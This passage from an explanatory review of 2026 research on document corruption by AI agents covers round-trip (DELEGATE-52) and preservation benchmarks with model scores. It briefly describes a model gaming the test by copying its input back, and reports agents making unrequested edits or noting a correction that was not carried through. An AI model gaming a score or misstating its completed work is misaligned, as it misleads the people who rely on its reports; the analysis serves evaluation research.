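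*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, May 2026), by the same three researchers, maintains that the reported errors are losses of meaning, not superficial differences in format. The parsers are meant to separate the two, so the claim holds only as far as they work. The original paper reports that low scores matched real loss or corruption when the researchers inspected them, but it doesn't give the number inspected.

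Some formatting errors also do real damage. If a missing bracket stops the accounting software from opening a file, the treasurer can't use the file. But someone who knows the format could fix the bracket in a minute, so a score near zero would greatly exaggerate the damage.

### Does the model attempt the edit?

A model that ignored both instructions and returned the ledger untouched would get a perfect reconstruction score, so the method assumes that models try to follow the instructions. Laban and colleagues checked this assumption on the sample of editing steps mentioned earlier. The judge, GPT 5.4, classed 93.8% of the steps as fully or partly executed, whether or not the result was correct, and only 3.0% as producing output that was unchanged, empty or unrelated to the task.

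Low scores don't seem to come from models refusing to try. In round trips that scored below 20%, the judge found that models attempted the edit in 82.3% of steps. About another 8% of steps were impossible because earlier errors had removed the content the instruction referred to.

The partial attempts, 16.7% of the sample, are a greater concern because they can inflate the scores, but the researchers' own figures suggest the effect is limited. Partial attempts accounted for 9.5% of the steps in near-perfect round trips and about 20% in round trips with middling or low scores. If models had often earned high scores by completing only part of an edit, partial attempts should be more common in the near-perfect round trips. The comparison isn't conclusive, because weaker models may both skip parts of an instruction and damage more of the document.

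This check depends on GPT 5.4, one of the tested models. The researchers had rejected its ratings of document similarity as unreliable, but they argue that judging whether a model attempted an edit is easier than judging whether the edit is right. That seems reasonable for an unchanged file, but less obviously so for a partial attempt, where the judge has to detect which parts of a long instruction the model left out.

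The assumption could also fail in future if developers train models to maximise their round-trip scores. Allamanis and colleagues note that such a model could learn to recite its input in the first step and copy it back in the second. Laban and colleagues, who suggest using DELEGATE-52 for training, give a similar warning and recommend rewarding the model for following the instruction as well as for preserving the content.

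### Do errors survive the return trip?

The score can only reflect a mistake in the first edit if the mistake is still there after the second. A model might notice an error and fix it, or make a second error that happens to cancel the first. Laban and colleagues consider cancellation very unlikely because models' errors are partly random.

That argument works for slips such as a mistyped amount, but not for a consistent misunderstanding. Suppose a ledger uses 03/04 for March 4, and an edit writes out the dates in words. A model that reads the date as 3 April will write "3 April", then change it back to 03/04 when it undoes the edit. Every date in the edited file could be wrong, and the rebuilt ledger would still match the original. Using one model for both edits makes such errors more likely to cancel out, because both sessions can share the misunderstanding.

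An error can also disappear because the second edit doesn't use the information that was wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes a system that translates an English statement about a program into a formal one, translates it back, and compares the two English versions clause by clause. In one example, the formal statement had an extra parenthesis, so no computer could run it. It still received a perfect score, presumably because the parenthesis had no counterpart in English. The system rejected it only because a separate check tested whether the code was valid.

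Some evidence suggests that current models usually pass errors on. When Skorobogat and colleagues read through difficult translations, they found that the stronger models often kept an awkward or overly literal phrase on the way back instead of smoothing it out. They think the models do this because they follow the instruction to translate faithfully. However, this observation comes from reading examples, and it concerns translation, where the text keeps the same structure. Splitting a ledger changes the structure, which makes errors easier to miss.

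When errors vanish in this way, the score is too high. Hidden errors therefore can't explain a low score, but they do mean that a high score doesn't prove the edited files were right.

### Are the edits really reversible?

If an edit destroys information, even a perfect model can't undo it, and the model loses points for a flaw in the test. Ordinary requests can do this, such as converting a ledger from dollars to euros. At an invented exchange rate of 0.92 euros to the dollar, $10.06 and $10.07 both become €9.26 after rounding, so no one can tell from the euro amount which was in the ledger.

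Laban and colleagues handle such cases by having the model keep records. For example, an instruction to rearrange the sections of a report may also tell the model to save the original order in a separate file so it can restore that order later. This makes many more edits reversible, but it also makes the requests a little artificial, since few people who want a report rearranged would ask for such a file. A model that did the main edit well but made a mistake in the extra file would also lose points.

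The tests before the main experiment should have caught most edits that were impossible to undo, because both test models would have scored badly on them. But if an edit loses only a little information, such as rounding euro amounts, the models could easily still score above the 80% threshold. A small part of the measured loss may therefore come from the edits rather than the models.

### What a score leaves open

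Even if all three assumptions hold, a reconstruction score describes a pair of edits and not a single one. This table shows what it would make of four cases with the ledger, assuming that everything else goes well:

| What the model does | Rebuilt ledger | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a $412 flight when splitting | The flight is missing | Falls |
| Splits correctly, then writes $421 for the flight when merging | The amount is wrong | Falls |
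| Puts a printer in the "Events" file instead of "Equipment", with the entry itself intact | Matches the original | None |
| Returns the ledger unchanged both times | Matches the original | None |

In one of the first two cases, the category files were already wrong before the merge, while in the other the merge introduced the errors. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases. A score of 90% after one round trip could mean that each edit preserved about 95% of the content, or that one was perfect and the other lost 10%. A treasurer who only wants the ledger split doesn't need the merge, so the score may overstate the damage to the files the treasurer receives.

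The misplaced printer has the opposite effect. It would lead the treasurer to report too much spending on events and too little on equipment, but merging the files by date removes any trace of the error. Laban and colleagues accept that a poor first edit can score highly if it is easy to reverse, and they describe the score as a measure of how well content survives repeated editing. Someone could also inspect the category files, but they would need to know what each file should contain, which the round trip was meant to make unnecessary.

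Microsoft Research describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and a diagnostic tool, and notes that its measure of corruption doesn't cover whether the model completed the task or whether a user would be satisfied. The model also gets only one attempt at each instruction, so the test doesn't include cases where a user notices a missing file and asks for it.

The test doesn't cover work that can't be undone, such as summarising. A model that moves ledger entries perfectly might still leave the most important fact out of a summary.

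## What the undo test found across 52 kinds of document

Laban and colleagues ran the test on 19 models from six developers. Each model took the documents through ten round trips (20 edits) and wrote the files out directly, without tools. The results date from April 2026, so they include no newer models.

Every model damaged the documents. The average reconstruction score after 20 edits was about 50%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ended at 80.9%. Here are the scores of 12 of the 19, in per cent:

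| Model | Developer | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Anthropic | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | OpenAI | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | OpenAI | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 |
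| GPT 5 | OpenAI | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT 4o | OpenAI | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT 5 Nano | OpenAI | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

Laban and colleagues stress that a short test doesn't always predict a long one. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip, but 16 points apart after ten. The order of the 19 models still hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the first scores and the last. One round trip is enough to tell good models from bad ones, but it gives a poor idea of how much a document will lose over a long series of edits.

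### What the 25% figure means

The study's best-known result is that leading models "corrupt an average of 25% of document content" over 20 edits. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, which lost 19.1, 26.9 and 28.5 points respectively, a mean of 24.8.

These figures are points on the similarity score, so 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words changed. A recipe that lost its tips would score 20 points lower, even if the tips were only two lines long.

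The figure also doesn't measure how often models make mistakes. IT Brew's *can you block the breach* reported that the three models "corrupted data about one-quarter of the time", but a model could damage a document in one edit out of 20 and still lose 25 points. Someone who asks for a single edit shouldn't expect to lose a quarter of the document. The three models lost an average of 4.9 points after one round trip, which includes both the edit and its reversal.

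Microsoft Research later reported the losses for strong models as a range, roughly 19% to 34%, instead of an average. That range matches the first five models in the table.

### Few domains pass, but Python does

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this standard in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain where most models (17 of 19) reached it. In about 80% of combinations of model and domain, the final score was 80% or lower, although this count includes small and outdated models that few people would now choose for such work.

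A domain's score is an average over about six documents, so one bad relay can decide the result. If five documents come back perfect and the sixth scores 88%, the average is 98% and the model counts as ready, but if the sixth scores 80%, the model fails. A model can also pass with errors in its documents, since a ledger that has lost 2 of its 100 entries could still score 98%.

Microsoft Research reported an average loss of less than 1% on Python. Laban and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check the answers during training, as it can with code. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Models are also trained on a great deal of Python, which could matter as much.

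The Python result doesn't necessarily contradict the study by Zhu and colleagues, in which models that repaired Python functions rewrote code they could have left alone. A request to fix a function leaves the model to decide what a good function looks like, while the instructions in DELEGATE-52 specify each edit precisely and leave less room for the model's own improvements. A good score on Python therefore doesn't show that a model will leave working code alone when the request is vaguer.

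### Why the losses slow down

GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first round trip and only 0.6 in its tenth. If it had gone on losing 5.7% of what was left each time, the final score would have been

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56,

or about 56%. The actual score was 71.5%.

Scores fall more slowly in later round trips partly because most documents have fewer than ten edits, so those round trips include requests the model has already carried out. GPT 5.4 repeated a single edit and its reversal ten times on one document from each of 50 domains. It scored 94.0% after the first round trip and 87.1% after the tenth, so the first did almost as much damage as the next nine together. When the edits varied, it ended at 66.9% on the same documents.

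An edit may put only some of the content at risk. Suppose a model splits a ledger by category and leaves out the two entries that have no category. The next time it splits the ledger, there are no such entries left to lose. Converting the amounts to euros puts other content at risk, so it can do new damage. Laban and colleagues suspect that the losses would have been greater if every document had come with ten or more different edits.

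Repeated edits can't fully explain why the losses slowed, because the slowing began before any edit was repeated. Every document has at least four edits, so the fourth round trip still used a new one, and GPT 5.4 lost 4.0% of what was left after the third.

Averaging over different documents also makes the loss appear to slow down. Imagine that half of the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 10% of what remains in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 95%. A steady loss of 5% would leave 60% after ten, but the average here is 67%, because the documents that lose nothing make up a growing share of what remains. The real documents also differ in how much they lose. Python files come back nearly intact, while others are badly damaged.

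The losses slow down but don't stop. Laban and colleagues extended the relays to 100 edits for four models by repeating the same edits. GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7% and GPT 4.1 to 33.3%. GPT 5.4 lost 13.5 points between the 10th edit and the 50th, and another 7.5 between the 50th and the 100th. It was still making new mistakes on requests it had already carried out several times on the same document.

### Most of the damage comes in a few sudden failures

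In most individual relays, the document comes back nearly perfect from several round trips and then loses a large part of its content in one. This pattern doesn't show in the average scores, which fall smoothly, as if each edit removed a little more of the document.

Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused between 80.9% (GPT 5.4) and 97.0% (GPT 5 Nano) of each model's total loss. Yet many 20-edit relays had none. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38.1% of its relays, Claude 4.6 Opus in 49.7% and GPT 5.4 in 55.2%.

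Critical failures lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by an average of 19.2 points per relay, counting the relays that had none. The 38.1% of relays that had critical failures lost about 50 points each to them. The equivalent loss was about 54 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 48 for GPT 5.4. The 25% average is therefore typical of few documents, because it combines documents that lost little with documents that lost around half of their score.

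This makes a run of good results less reassuring than it seems. GPT 5.4 had no critical failure in the first three round trips of 69.9% of its relays, but 36% of those relays had one in the next seven. A treasurer who stops checking because the first few files are correct could easily miss a serious error in a later one.

Some of these drops could be parser failures rather than lost content. If so, scores should recover when a later edit fixes the format, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of that recovery. GPT 5.4's drops added up to 32.7 points per relay, but its final loss was 28.5 points, so its scores recovered by about 4 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered about 3 points out of 22. Most of the lost points were never recovered, as one would expect if the content was gone, though the estimate doesn't rule out formatting errors that lasted until the end of the relay.

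Laban and colleagues also conclude that stronger models are no better at avoiding small errors, and do well only because their critical failures are fewer and come later. The evidence for the first claim is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 3.0 points per relay to drops of less than 10 points, and GPT 5 Nano, the worst model, lost about 2.8. But GPT 5 Nano had already lost 70% of the average document in the first round trip, so it had far less content left to make small errors in.

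### Missing content and wrong content

Laban and colleagues used their element counts to split the loss into deletion and corruption in the 38 domains where such a count makes sense. If n is the number of elements at the start, m the number at the end and s the score, then

coverage = m/n, or 1 if m is larger than n,

deletion = 1 − coverage,

corruption = coverage − s.

Suppose a ledger has 20 entries, 18 of them come back, and the score is 0.75. Coverage is 18/20, or 0.90, so deletion accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25 loss and corruption for the remaining 0.15.

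Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for the two weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Deletion is easier to notice because the document gets shorter. A ledger damaged by a stronger model is more likely to have the right number of entries but errors inside them.

GPT 4o lost 85 points in all, roughly 25 of them to corruption and 60 to deletion. Claude 4.6 Opus lost roughly 20 points to corruption and 7 to deletion. Corruption makes up most of the loss for Claude 4.6 Opus because deletion fell so much, not because stronger models corrupt more. The figures for corruption and deletion are approximate, since the percentages used to calculate them come from 38 domains and the total losses from all 52.

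A second analysis found a smaller difference between the models. Laban and colleagues labelled each failure by type, such as lost content, invented content or an arithmetic error, and then grouped the labels. Deletion made up 28% of the failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o. Both results can be right, because the first method gives a file that breaks off halfway much more weight than a single wrong total, while the second counts each as one failure. The first method may also overstate deletion in weak models, because it treats a file the parser can't read as if the model had deleted everything.

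### Longer documents and irrelevant files

Laban and colleagues tested how document length affects GPT 5.4, using five kinds of document that consist of lists: ledgers, calendars, playlists, satellite data and spreadsheets. They took one document of about 10,000 tokens of each kind and removed entries to make five shorter versions. The same six edits applied to every version, and there were no irrelevant files.

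| Length of document | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 tokens | 98.4% | 89.9% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 6,000 tokens | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 8,000 tokens | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Each additional 1,000 tokens of document length lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The pattern is clear after ten round trips but uneven after one, which isn't surprising with only five documents of each length.

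The extra damage in longer documents grew about fivefold while the number of round trips grew tenfold. Long documents kept losing more than short ones, but the gap widened more slowly as the relay went on. This is a simpler description of the results than the one Laban and colleagues give, in which length and number of edits multiply each other's effects and the damage snowballs.

Irrelevant files did less harm. Laban and colleagues repeated the main experiment without them for four OpenAI models. GPT 5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8% and GPT 5.2's from 66.1% to 74.5%, while GPT 4.1 gained only 2.8 points. As with length, the effect was barely visible after a single round trip, when GPT 5.4 gained 0.4 points and GPT 4.1 did slightly worse without the irrelevant files.

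Each document came with roughly 10,000 tokens of distractors, so 1,000 tokens of distractors lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.6 points over ten round trips, compared with 3.6 points for 1,000 tokens of the document itself. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different documents, but the difference is large. It makes sense if much of the damage happens when the model writes the document out again, because it only has to read and ignore the distractors.

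### Which documents and edits go wrong

Laban and colleagues sorted the 52 domains into five categories. For GPT 5.2, the average scores after a single round trip were:

- Science and engineering: 97.3%
- Code and configuration: 95.6%
- Creative and media: 94.4%
- Structured records, which include ledgers: 91.5%
- Everyday documents: 89.9%

The average loss was almost four times as large for everyday documents as for scientific and engineering ones. These figures come from the trial runs Laban and colleagues used to check the edits, and other models may have different strengths.

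They then checked which document properties went with high or low scores. They report the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. Documents with many repeated phrases did better (d = 0.26), and those with many numbers did slightly better (d = 0.16). Documents with a high share of the small words typical of prose, such as "the" and "of", did worse (d = −0.26).

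Laban and colleagues conclude that models handle structured files better than natural language. This is true on average, but the effects are small and the categories don't follow the rule closely. Creative documents had the most prose-like wording of the five categories but scored higher than structured records. Each domain also has its own scoring program, so a domain may score low partly because its program deducts more for errors.

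The kind of document affects the risk of sudden failure. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's critical failures had been spread at random across documents, with six documents to a domain, only about three of the 52 domains would have had none. But the model reached the 98% needed to count as ready in 11 domains, which is hardly possible in a domain where one document has had a critical failure. The failures must have been concentrated in some domains, so good results with one kind of file are weak evidence of how the model will do with another.

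The kind of edit made little difference to the score. Laban and colleagues tagged the edits with 11 operations, such as sorting or arithmetic, and compared the tags with GPT 5.2's scores on 14,973 single round trips. The model scored slightly lower on edits that split or merged files (a correlation of −0.080) and on edits that sorted content into classes (−0.076). Splitting the Hack Club ledger by category involves both. The model scored slightly higher on edits that only changed pieces of text (0.068). With so many round trips, even tiny correlations are statistically reliable, but a correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

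Combining many operations may matter more. Edits with one operation averaged 94.0%, and those with five averaged 82.6%. However, only about 5% of the edits involved four or more operations, so the average for five is based on few edits.

Laban and colleagues also tried the method on six photographs with nine image models, and the best final score was 30.4%. The image score measures visual similarity, not content, so it can't be compared directly with the text scores.

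### Newer models

Scores on DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, from March 2026. Laban and colleagues take this as a sign of rapid progress, but the improvement was uneven. OpenAI's o1, only a month newer than that version of GPT 4o, scored 48.1%. GPT 5 scored 48.3% eight months after o1, and GPT 5.4 scored 23 points higher seven months later.

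As of early December 2026, no DELEGATE-52 scores appear to be public for later models, such as Claude Opus 5 from July. The main results therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of the best current models.

*The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) tested how accurately agents extract information from clinical trial protocols. One task was to copy out the table showing which procedures take place at each visit. On a measure that penalises both missing and wrong entries, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 54.7%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 86.0% five months later. Since July, the leading agents have all scored between 83.7% and 86.8%. Because Claude Opus 5 did so much better than its predecessor on this task, it would probably do better on DELEGATE-52 too. It is hard to guess how much better, because an agent that extracts a table doesn't have to carry a whole document through 20 edits.

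There is also evidence that repeated rewriting remains a problem for more capable models. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that keep notes from past tasks and revise them as they work. In one experiment, four models had full control over their notes. The notes at first made all four more accurate than they were without notes, but accuracy then peaked and declined well before the 400th step. More capable models peaked at a different point and still declined. The amount of text doesn't seem to be the cause, since GPT-5.5 lost only 1.8 points, a difference that could be chance, when its input grew from about 250,000 tokens to 733,000. However, keeping notes involves condensing them, while editing a ledger doesn't require leaving anything out.

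## Checking an edited file for changes nobody requested

An undo test scores the restored document, but the user receives the edited one. If a model corrects a number in a report but doesn't update the chart next to it, the model can still restore the original perfectly, because the chart never changed. To catch that kind of error, a tester has to work out what the edited file should contain before looking at it.

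A preservation check tests whether content outside the scope of the request is unchanged in the returned file. Testers make one list of what must stay the same and another of the changes the request calls for. They accept the file only if every item on both lists passes.

### The acceptance rule

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) uses this method in OfficeEditBench, a test with 170 editing tasks for spreadsheets, presentations and Word documents. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January 2024 as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours (MWh), but the source records give 20,075,477. Two digits are swapped, which makes the workbook's total 630,000 MWh too high. The user wants the total corrected in the workbook and in the slides for a meeting.

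The edit must change the total in the workbook, the value behind the chart in the slides, and the conclusions that depend on it. The raw records and the figures for other states and months must stay as they are, and the chart must remain an editable chart.

In symbols, let W₀ be the original files and Ŵ the returned ones. Each required change t is a test that gives 1 if the change is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each protected item q is something a program can read from the files, such as the value of a cell. If T is the list of required changes and Q the list of protected items, the files have to satisfy

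t(Ŵ) = 1 for every t in T, and q(Ŵ) ≡ q(W₀) for every q in Q.

The sign ≡ means "the same for the purposes of this task", which leaves the tester to decide how exact the match has to be. Writing c = 1 for a check that passes and c = 0 for one that fails, the verdict on n checks is

A = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ,

so a single failure makes A zero. Here is the rule for three possible results of the electricity task, with the lists cut down to four items:

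| What the model does | Workbook | Chart | Conclusions | Raw records | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects only the workbook | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes all three corrections but also alters the raw records | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes all three corrections and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first result is under-editing and the second is over-editing. All three products that Wu and Wu tested passed this particular task.

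People who ask for a corrected total expect the raw records to stay the same, but they seldom say so. Some tests make this explicit, including *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), whose prompt instructs agents to "strictly avoid altering any cells that already contain values" unless told otherwise. This probably makes the test a little easier than ordinary delegation, since a similar clause reduced over-editing of code.

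### Files that open but don't pass

Wu and Wu tested two office assistants, WorkBuddy and Doubao, and OpenAI's agent Codex, whose model is listed in the records as GPT-6 Sol. They froze the results on September 26, 2026. Each easy task is a small edit to one file. Medium tasks are edits to business documents, some of them linked. Each hard task involves a workbook of up to 220,000 rows, a presentation of up to 142 slides and a Word document of up to 104 pages.

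| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50) | 43 passed | 29 passed | 42 passed |
| Medium (70) | 37 passed | 35 passed | 44 passed |
| Hard (50) | 0 passed | 0 passed | 0 passed |

On the hard tasks, the products returned a full set of valid files in 92% to 100% of cases, but none of the 150 results satisfied everything on the two lists, which Wu and Wu together call the contract.

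The preservation checks can't be the only reason, because none of the results had all the required changes right either. Average scores for required changes were between 35 and 44 out of 100. Preservation scores were higher, between 73 and 83, but returning the files untouched would have scored 100 for preservation. So the products left much of the work undone or wrong, and also changed content they should have left alone.

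The easy tasks separate the two problems better. Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 but passed only 42. In the other eight, a sheet called "Lists" was hidden in the original workbook and visible in the returned one. Hidden sheets often hold data such as the options for a drop-down menu, and a colleague who sees one may edit or delete it. The workbooks may still have worked, and Wu and Wu don't claim otherwise.

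On the medium tasks, Codex made every required change correctly in 49 cases but failed five of them on something else. WorkBuddy made every required change correctly in 45 cases and failed eight of them on something else. In one of its other failures, WorkBuddy correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the supplier must first provide a compliant invoice. The customer therefore lost a reason to withhold payment.

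### What a strict pass rate can hide

A strict rule gets harsher as the list gets longer. The hard tasks involve between 34 and 63 checks each. Suppose a product passes each check 95% of the time and the checks are independent. Its chance of passing 50 of them is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

so it would fail about 92% of such tasks while getting nearly everything right. The real products weren't that close, since their average scores on the hard tasks were between 44 and 51 out of 100. But the best single result scored 90, and it counts as the same failure as a set of files that never arrived. Wu and Wu warn that zero passes doesn't mean every result was useless.

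Averages can hide as much as the strict rule does. To test their checker, Wu and Wu took correct solutions to the easy tasks and added one unrelated change to each. The strict rule rejected all 50 altered solutions, but they still averaged 90 out of 100. Codex averaged 98.4 on the easy tasks, even though 8 of the 20 workbooks contained unrelated changes.

The results are a poor basis for ranking the products. Wu and Wu didn't match the settings or the number of attempts. WorkBuddy needed three tries to deliver one of the easy tasks, and Doubao's hard results come from a corrected version after reruns. Doubao's low score on easy tasks also comes almost entirely from presentations, where it passed 1 of 20. When a presentation failed the structure check, the program could no longer identify each object, so it marked the remaining checks as failed even though the content may have been fine.

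Nobody has judged the outputs by hand either, so it is unknown how many of the rejected files a user would have accepted.

### Why a typed bullet can look right and still be wrong

In Microsoft Word, someone can type "3." at the start of a line or make the line the third item of a list, and the two can look identical. If a colleague later inserts an item after the second, Word renumbers a real list, but typed numbers stay as they are and the document ends up with two items numbered 3. A typed bullet causes a similar problem because Word treats it as an ordinary character and can't change its style or level along with the rest of the list.

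*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks the document's structure instead of its appearance. Its program opens the returned file in Word and reads it through Word's object model, which represents a document as objects such as paragraphs, lists and comments, each with its own properties. For a list item, the program reads the number and level that Word has assigned. It also checks some of the surrounding content, such as the text of other paragraphs.

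The spreadsheet equivalent of a typed bullet is a fixed number in place of a formula. In one OfficeEditBench task, the person operating WorkBuddy reported that it had replaced an AVERAGE formula with the formula's current result. The number was right, but it didn't update when the checker changed the source data.

WordEval, from November 2026, has 642 cases, of which 546 ask for a single edit and 96 combine several. These are the pass rates for two of the eight agent systems and for people:

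| | All cases | Single edits | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 87.1% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| Three people, average | 82.8% | 85.2% | 69.4% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6) | 66.7% | 67.6% | 61.5% |

The people had to make every edit themselves, though they could look up help or ask an AI for advice on an optional second attempt. Claude Code beat the average of the three people but not the best of them, who scored 88.3%. Codex's score is low partly because it returned no document or an invalid one in 18.4% of all cases, which is more than half of its failures.

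Claude Code returned a valid but incorrect document in 59 cases. Most had the wrong value for a setting or the wrong structure. Only one included a change nobody had asked for, and in four more the change affected the wrong part of the document. These low counts offer limited reassurance, because the researchers generated the documents for the test and put in only what each edit needed, so there was little else to damage.

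### Unrequested changes in real documents

*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real Word documents from the web. The researchers removed the formatting from one object in each document, such as a table or a heading, and had agents restore it. Some instructions listed every setting, while others named a similar object to copy or left the agent to find one. The researchers then checked whether the object's formatting was fully correct and, separately, whether every other object they could compare had kept its content and formatting. Each system made 840 attempts.

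| System | Formatting fully correct | Nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 60.2% | 90.6% |
| Claude Code (GLM 5.2) | 36.0% | 90.2% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Kimi CLI (Kimi K2.6) | 31.5% | 85.1% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 41.5% | 62.7% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 32.3% | 55.7% |

Even the best system passed the preservation check in only 90.6% of attempts on a task that concerned a single object. Common faults were altered text, formatting that spread to unrelated objects, and changes to the structure of other objects. A tiny change can count as a failure, so this pass rate isn't comparable with a reconstruction score.

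Skill at the task doesn't explain the differences. GPT-5.5 restored the formatting more often than GLM 5.2 but changed other things almost four times as often. The harness may matter more than the model, since Claude Code preserved about 90% of documents with models from two companies. The study can't confirm this, because it ran Codex only with OpenAI's models.

The way an agent edits a file can also damage it. A Word file is a compressed folder of XML files, which store the text and formatting as labelled code. Some agents unpacked the folder, changed the code and packed it up again. In some failures Ding and colleagues inspected, the software that saved the code had renamed labels, but other parts of the file still used the old names. Word may then fail to open the file, or open it but drop the changes without warning.

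Newer results from presentations are somewhat better. In *EditPPT*, Kim, Jung and Choo (2026) tested editing systems on 183 tasks with slide decks that people had made for talks, lectures and reports. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 completed 73.8% of the tasks without any unauthorised change. On 93.9% of the slides where it edited the right objects, it damaged nothing else.

### Corrections that don't reach every file

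Checking for unrequested changes will miss some errors. In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 11 professional projects from real materials with the help of experts. The projects consist of 150 smaller tasks, and new material and client feedback arrive along the way. The agents work from their own earlier files, so they have to update those files when the facts change.

In a financial review, the client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 recorded the new amount in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the spending schedule, where later calculations still used it. Comparing the schedule with the previous version would show no difference, so a check only for unrequested changes would miss the error. Anyone who reads the change note will think the correction is done.

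Some edits also left contradictory wording elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol stated in an audit summary that nobody had verified whether the records were complete, but the detailed workpaper still described the sample as complete. In the OfficeEditBench tasks, WorkBuddy changed a rule to count flights as delayed if they were at least 15 minutes late, but a summary and a timeline still listed a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time.

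In DeliverBench's audit project, the systems were better at making a change than at carrying it through to other files. All seven addressed the issues reviewers had raised. Four passed the check on whether the change had reached the other affected files, and only one passed the check on tracing it from file to file. This is a single project with a handful of criteria, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

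The systems' average scores for the final set of files across the 11 projects ranged from 40.4 to 65.0 out of 100, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest. Every system scored at least 11 points lower on the final files than on the smaller tasks. Inconsistencies between files contributed to this, but the final score also covers other qualities, such as whether the client can tell what to do next. The grader was a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which agreed with experts on 93% of 478 decisions, though these all concerned one system's work on three of the projects.

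A tester can't find these errors just by checking that the files agree, because all the files may repeat the same wrong figure. Someone has to work out the right figure from the evidence and list every place that depends on it. Some editing systems try to track these dependencies automatically.

### What counts as a harmless change

The checks in OfficeEditBench sometimes reject good work. In another task with the same electricity total, Codex put the exact figure, 20.075477 million MWh, in the chart. The program rejected it because the reference solution had rounded the total to 20.0755 million, which is 23 MWh higher.

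Park and colleagues measured how often this happens with different methods. Three people judged 258 documents that agents had edited, and the majority accepted 167 and rejected 91. The researchers compared those verdicts with five automatic methods:

| Method | Good edits rejected | Bad edits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Word's own function for comparing documents | 59.9% | 2.2% |
| WordEval's check of objects and properties | 16.8% | 5.5% |
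| LLM judge (GPT-6 Astra) | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Page images, similarity of at least 0.99 | 16.2% | 45.1% |
| Page images, similarity of at least 0.999 | 27.5% | 7.7% |

Word's comparison function flags too many differences as errors. Comparing page images at the looser threshold accepted nearly half of the bad edits. The object check made 33 mistakes in total and the LLM judge made 31, but the object check accepted only 5 bad edits, compared with the judge's 11. The object check is therefore the better choice for someone worried about unnoticed changes.

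With these error rates, a difference of a few points between two systems' WordEval scores could come from the checker. Claude Code failed only 12.9% of the cases in total, so the check can't have rejected 16.8% of its good edits. The rate at which it rejects good edits must therefore vary between systems or kinds of edit.

A check of a file's objects can miss problems that anyone would notice on the page, so appearance still matters. Kim and colleagues audited 3,149 slides that their own system had edited and flagged 116 with a new visual defect, such as text that overflowed its box. Inspecting the page cannot replace the object check either. When Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 pictures of a document before and after formatting changes, with a checklist of 81 possible changes, it found only about a third of the changes.

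Kim and colleagues have the clearest way of handling ambiguous requests. They mark every object on the slides to be edited as one that must change, may change or must not change. If the user asks for a new font for all body text, the request may or may not include footnotes, so a footnote's font may change but its size, colour and wording may not. They needed the "may change" category in 32 of the 183 tasks. Without it, their own system's success rate would have been up to 5.5 percentage points lower, depending on whether they required those objects to change or forbade it.

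Another option is to deduct points for damage instead of rejecting the file. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, first check that a file is usable at all. If it is, the score is

max(0, P − D) / M,

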